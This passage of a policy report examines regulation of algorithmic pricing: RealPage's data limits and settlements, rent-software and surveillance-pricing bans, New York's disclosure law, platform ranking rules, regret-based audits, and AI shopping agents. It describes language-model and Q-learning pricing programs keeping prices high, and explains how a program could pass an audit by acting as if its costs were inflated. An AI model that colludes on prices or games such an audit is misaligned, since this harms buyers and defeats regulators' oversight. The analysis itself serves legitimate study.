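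Whether the extra ads harm poorer users depends on what the ads offer. If they only take up space on the screen, the Facebook experiment suggests that they do most people little harm. If they lead people to more expensive products or worse sellers, poorer users would bear more of the harm. Comparing the advertised products with ordinary search results, as Schnadower Mustri and colleagues did for ads on websites, would help settle the question.

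## Laws and design rules, and the evidence on whether they help

Lawmakers and economists have proposed several ways to protect buyers from automated pricing. Some limit the data that rival firms' software can use, some ban prices based on personal data, and some make firms tell buyers how they set a price. Others change the marketplace or check the pricing program itself. American states and cities have passed laws faster than researchers can study them, so little direct evidence supports some of the rules already in force.

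| Approach | Status on 5 December 2026 | Evidence on how it affects buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rivals' data | In force for RealPage and in more than a dozen cities and counties | Models disagree, and the effect on rents is still unknown |
| Bans on personalised prices | Enacted in three states and Seattle, passed by New York City's council | Models and one firm's price experiment |
| Notices about personal data | In force in New York state | Tests of other kinds of disclosure |
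| Marketplace rules that reward price cuts | Proposed | Theory and simulations |
| Audits of pricing programs | Proposed | Theory |
| Price comparison | Widely used | Field data, with mixed results |

### Limits on the data landlords share

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its rent software reduced competition between landlords, and they settled in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage's software from using a rival landlord's unpublished data, such as actual rents and occupancy, to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. The models may not identify patterns in any area smaller than a state. The software can therefore estimate how tenants across Texas respond to a rent increase, but it cannot take into account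 an unpublished rent cut at a rival building across the street.

Under other terms, any limit the software sets on how far a recommended rent can move in a day must be the same for increases and decreases. The software must not lower the number of apartments a landlord aims to let, a rule that makes it harder to raise rents by leaving apartments empty. RealPage also must not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. A court-appointed monitor checks that the company complies.

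Hiding rivals' actual rents could weaken coordination, because a landlord has more to gain from a discount that its rivals cannot see. But RealPage may still use public asking rents. In Fish and colleagues' simulations, language models reached high prices when given no information about their rival except its prices.

RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman said that the unpublished rents were typically lower than advertised ones and that using them had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (Fortune, 2025). This is plausible, since software that uses only asking rents may overestimate what rivals' tenants pay. Doane and colleagues' model supports RealPage's argument, but Calder-Wang and Kim's data suggest the opposite. All of this evidence comes from models or from data that predate the settlement.

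A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's own case was continuing.

Tenants brought separate lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment companies, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by the tenants' lawyers at Hausfeld, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants on 15 October 2026, worth $359.9 million in total. The settlements cover leases over about seven years, and the total equals about three and a half months of higher rents at Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of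 $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments.

No court has found that RealPage or the landlords broke the law. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the tenants' settlements, both sides settled to avoid the risk and cost of further litigation. A settlement can change what firms do without establishing whether their earlier conduct raised rents.

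### Bans on rent-setting software

In October 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first state ban on using pricing algorithms to set residential rents. The ban took effect that December and, according to Newsday, covers any software that recommends rents, renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels.

RealPage sued before the law took effect. It argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that its product is advice about renting properties and that the First Amendment protects this advice as speech. The state responds that the algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow, according to Multifamily Dive. A federal court has since blocked part of the law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

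Most city laws are narrower, and many ban only software that uses rivals' unpublished data. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 cities and counties with laws on rent-pricing software, the last of which takes effect in January 2027. San Francisco's penalty can reach $1,000 per apartment for each month of use, which is 40 times Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 estimate. Tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia filed lawsuits under these laws in July and August 2026.

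Opponents point to rising rents in places with bans. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents rose 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco. These figures are weak evidence that bans raise rents. San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, so the city's entire 16.9% increase came after it began. There is also no comparison with similar cities without bans, and cities may adopt bans because their rents are already rising.

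Researchers could do better by comparing rents before and after each city's law took effect, because the dates are spread over more than two years. But software suppliers have also changed their products in response to the lawsuits and settlements. If a supplier removed rivals' data everywhere at once, rents in cities with and without bans might change together, and the comparison would miss the effect.

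### Bans on personalised prices

On 12 November 2026 New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban firms from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. The city could fine a firm up to $1,000 per violation. The bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, including loyalty schemes and discounts for students and veterans (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026).

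The bill was awaiting Mayor Zohran Mamdani's signature on 17 November, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). Mamdani had welcomed its passage. If a New York mayor neither signs nor vetoes a bill within 30 days, it becomes law.

New York's legislature passed its own ban on surveillance pricing in June but left digital price tags legal, as Campbell reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). Hochul had not signed that bill by 13 November, and supporters feared she would insist on changes that weakened it. There was no news of either signature by 5 December.

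Seattle adopted a ban on surveillance pricing in October. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey also have bans, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. The center campaigns for such laws.

The best argument for a ban is that anonymity protects shoppers. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that consumers lose an advantage when a seller can judge how much each of them would pay. In the extreme case, perfect price discrimination, the seller charges each shopper the most they would pay. Shoppers also cannot easily respond to a personal price without knowing what others pay.

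Supporters' examples show that firms can vary prices in this way, but not how often they do. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes one example the council cited, in which Target's app listed a television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside a store or in its car park. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a California lawsuit over location-based prices. The council also cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, but one person's account is weak evidence for such a specific claim. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, told Marketplace that personalised pricing was not yet widespread among mainstream retailers.

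Opponents of a ban on personalised pricing can argue that it would take low prices away from people who need them. At ZipRecruiter, 63% of employers would have received a quote below the best single price, although customers as a group would have lost. Lawmakers who want to protect the largest number of buyers might therefore reject a ban that lawmakers concerned with total consumer surplus would support. Rhodes and Zhou's model gives a second reason for caution, because personalised prices can make rivals compete harder when nearly everyone buys and all the firms have good data.

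A milder rule would limit how far a personal price could exceed the standard one. Dubé and Misra's estimates with a $499 cap suggest that such a limit could prevent much of the harm while keeping many of the discounts, but the estimates cover only one firm.

The exemption for discounts in New York City's bill could allow much of the same personalised pricing to continue. A shop that wants to charge one customer $60 and another $45 could list the product at $60 and send the second customer a $15 coupon. Whether the bill prevents this depends on what the city accepts as a genuine and transparent discount. If the city is strict, shops may withdraw coupons that help people on low incomes, but if it is lenient, firms can still set personal prices through discounts.

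Random price tests may also fall outside the ban. EPIC describes the bill as covering algorithms that use personal data to offer customers different prices. Instacart's tests did the most to draw attention to personalised pricing, but the evidence suggests that the company assigned shoppers to them at random. If so, it did not use personal data in this way, and the tests might have been legal under the bill.

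Enforcement will depend on detecting violations. A firm that overcharges someone by $5 risks a $1,000 fine, so breaking the law is profitable only if fewer than one in 200 such sales leads to a fine. But shoppers cannot see the prices other shoppers are shown, and a price difference can also come from changing demand or a random test. The city would need access to firms' records, or paired-account audits like those suggested for Instacart.

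### Telling buyers how a firm set the price

New York state's 2025 Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act already requires firms that set prices using a customer's data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, brought the first legal challenge to the law, arguing that it forced shops to make a misleading and controversial statement. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025).

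The result depended on which legal test applied. A law that restricts advertising or other commercial speech must directly advance a substantial public interest without restricting too much, while a law that requires a factual and uncontroversial statement need only be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The judge applied the second, easier test because the sentence is true whenever a firm has to display it and shops remain free to add their own explanation.

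The National Retail Federation has appealed, arguing in its *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that the judge chose the wrong test and did so too early. EPIC (2026) filed a brief in support of the law in February, and no ruling had been reported by 5 December. Bans may face a harder challenge than notices. The lawyer Peter Devlin wrote in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) that laws on personalised pricing now face a First Amendment test.

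New York's notice gives buyers little help in choosing. If a product normally costs $50 and a shop offers it to one person for $45 and to another for $55, both see the same notice, so neither can tell from it whether to buy now or look elsewhere. They could if it also gave the standard price. The notice could still affect prices if firms stop personalising them to avoid displaying it, but some buyers would then lose discounts.

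Tests of other disclosures suggest that their content and timing matter. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and labels had little effect on how many people chose the books a chatbot promoted. At StubHub, people spent less and chose cheaper seats when they saw the full price from the start. They could use the full price to compare seats, whereas the labels only disclosed that somebody had an interest in what people chose. New York's disclosure is more like the labels, so these experiments give some reason to expect a small effect.

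The Federal Trade Commission also addressed the subject in a draft policy statement in August 2026. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law, so even a final version would not create a new duty like New York's.

### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can encourage competition without knowing how sellers' software works, because it decides which products shoppers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. In the simplest version, the platform shows shoppers only the cheapest sellers, so a small price cut can win many customers.

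A drawback of the rule is that shoppers lose some choice. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built, consumer surplus is 0.72 when both sellers charge the competitive price. If the platform showed only the cheaper seller and this drove the price down to cost, surplus would rise to 1.00. But if the sellers shared the position and charged the most profitable price for a single displayed product, 1.80, surplus would be only 0.29, which is less than the 0.33 buyers get when both products are shown at the monopoly price.

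Sellers' Q-learning programs can take turns winning a platform's prominent position. Johnson and colleagues found that the platform may therefore need a rule that depends on past behaviour, giving a seller that wins the position by cutting its price an advantage in keeping it. A rival then cannot take its turn just by undercutting slightly. In their simulations, rules of this kind broke up the rotation and led to low prices.

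The platform can gain too, because lower prices bring more sales and more commission. But it also earns money by selling prominent positions, and in Affonso's simulation this led the platform to favour high bidders. A platform might therefore adopt a pro-competitive ranking only if the extra commission exceeds the advertising income it gives up. Nobody can tell from simulations how often it does.

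### Auditing a program from its prices

A regulator could also check whether a pricing program behaves competitively. A firm can tell a language model not to coordinate with rivals, but such instructions gave inconsistent results in simulations, so it is safer to examine the prices the program charges. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a statistical test for checking competitive behaviour this way.

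The auditor checks, for each price a program has charged, whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions, given rivals' prices at the time. The profit the program missed is called its regret. A program that competes well should have little regret once it has had time to learn.

Suppose two programs in the Calvano market both charge 1.78, and each earns 0.322 per period. Either program could have earned 0.355 by charging about 1.60 while its rival stayed at 1.78. That is about 10% more than it actually earned, so both programs would fail a strict audit. If both charged the competitive benchmark of 1.47, neither could have earned more at another price, so both would pass.

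This approach avoids much of the dispute about why Q-learners keep prices high. A program fails the test whether it avoids undercutting because it has learned that rivals retaliate or because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. The auditor does not need to establish intent or find a message between the sellers.

The test can also identify which seller is responsible when only one is. In the earlier example, a rival charged £10 on 40% of days and £3.90 on the rest, which led a learning program to charge £9.99. The learning program would pass because £9.99 was its best reply, but the rival would fail because it earned about £2.34 a day when it could have earned £9.98 by slightly undercutting the learner. A regulator that audited only the learner would miss this, so regulators would need data from every important seller.

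The main weakness is that a program can pass by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) showed in a follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. In the Calvano market, a price of 1.78 would look competitive if each unit cost 1.35 to supply instead of 1. An auditor with access to supplier invoices could probably detect a 35% exaggeration. Detection would be harder for apartments, where even Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer the cost of letting one more unit.

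An audit also cannot detect harm that does not come from weak competition. A single seller that charges the monopoly price has no regret, and neither does a competitive seller that profits from misleading its customers.

### Price comparison and agents that work for buyers

Price comparison has better field evidence than the other design changes. In Israel, supermarkets had to start publishing their prices online in 2015. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) found that prices then fell by 4–5%. But *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) found that a similar rule for petrol stations in Chile raised their margins by about 9% on average, and that the effect depended on how actively local drivers searched.

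Published prices help buyers find the cheapest seller, but they also help sellers watch each other, as in the German petrol market. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers or sellers use the data more.

AI agents that shop for people could shift this balance by making comparison almost effortless. In the Calvano formula, the number 0.25 measures how much shoppers care about differences between the products other than price. If agents cut it to 0.125, a given price difference would move many more customers, and the competitive price would fall from 1.47 to 1.25. The monopoly price would fall only from 1.93 to 1.86, and the profit sellers could gain by coordinating would more than double. Shopping agents would therefore help buyers a great deal if sellers kept competing, but they would also give sellers more reason to coordinate.

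An agent could also protect a buyer from personalised prices by asking for a quote without revealing the buyer's identity, or by checking several accounts. This would be more useful to the buyer than New York's notice, because it would show whether a lower price was available. Sellers might respond by refusing to quote prices to anonymous agents.

The agent also has to choose well, and the models in the ACES benchmark were biased towards products near the top of the list. A shopping service that takes commission from sellers also has an incentive to recommend the wrong product, even if its software compares prices perfectly.
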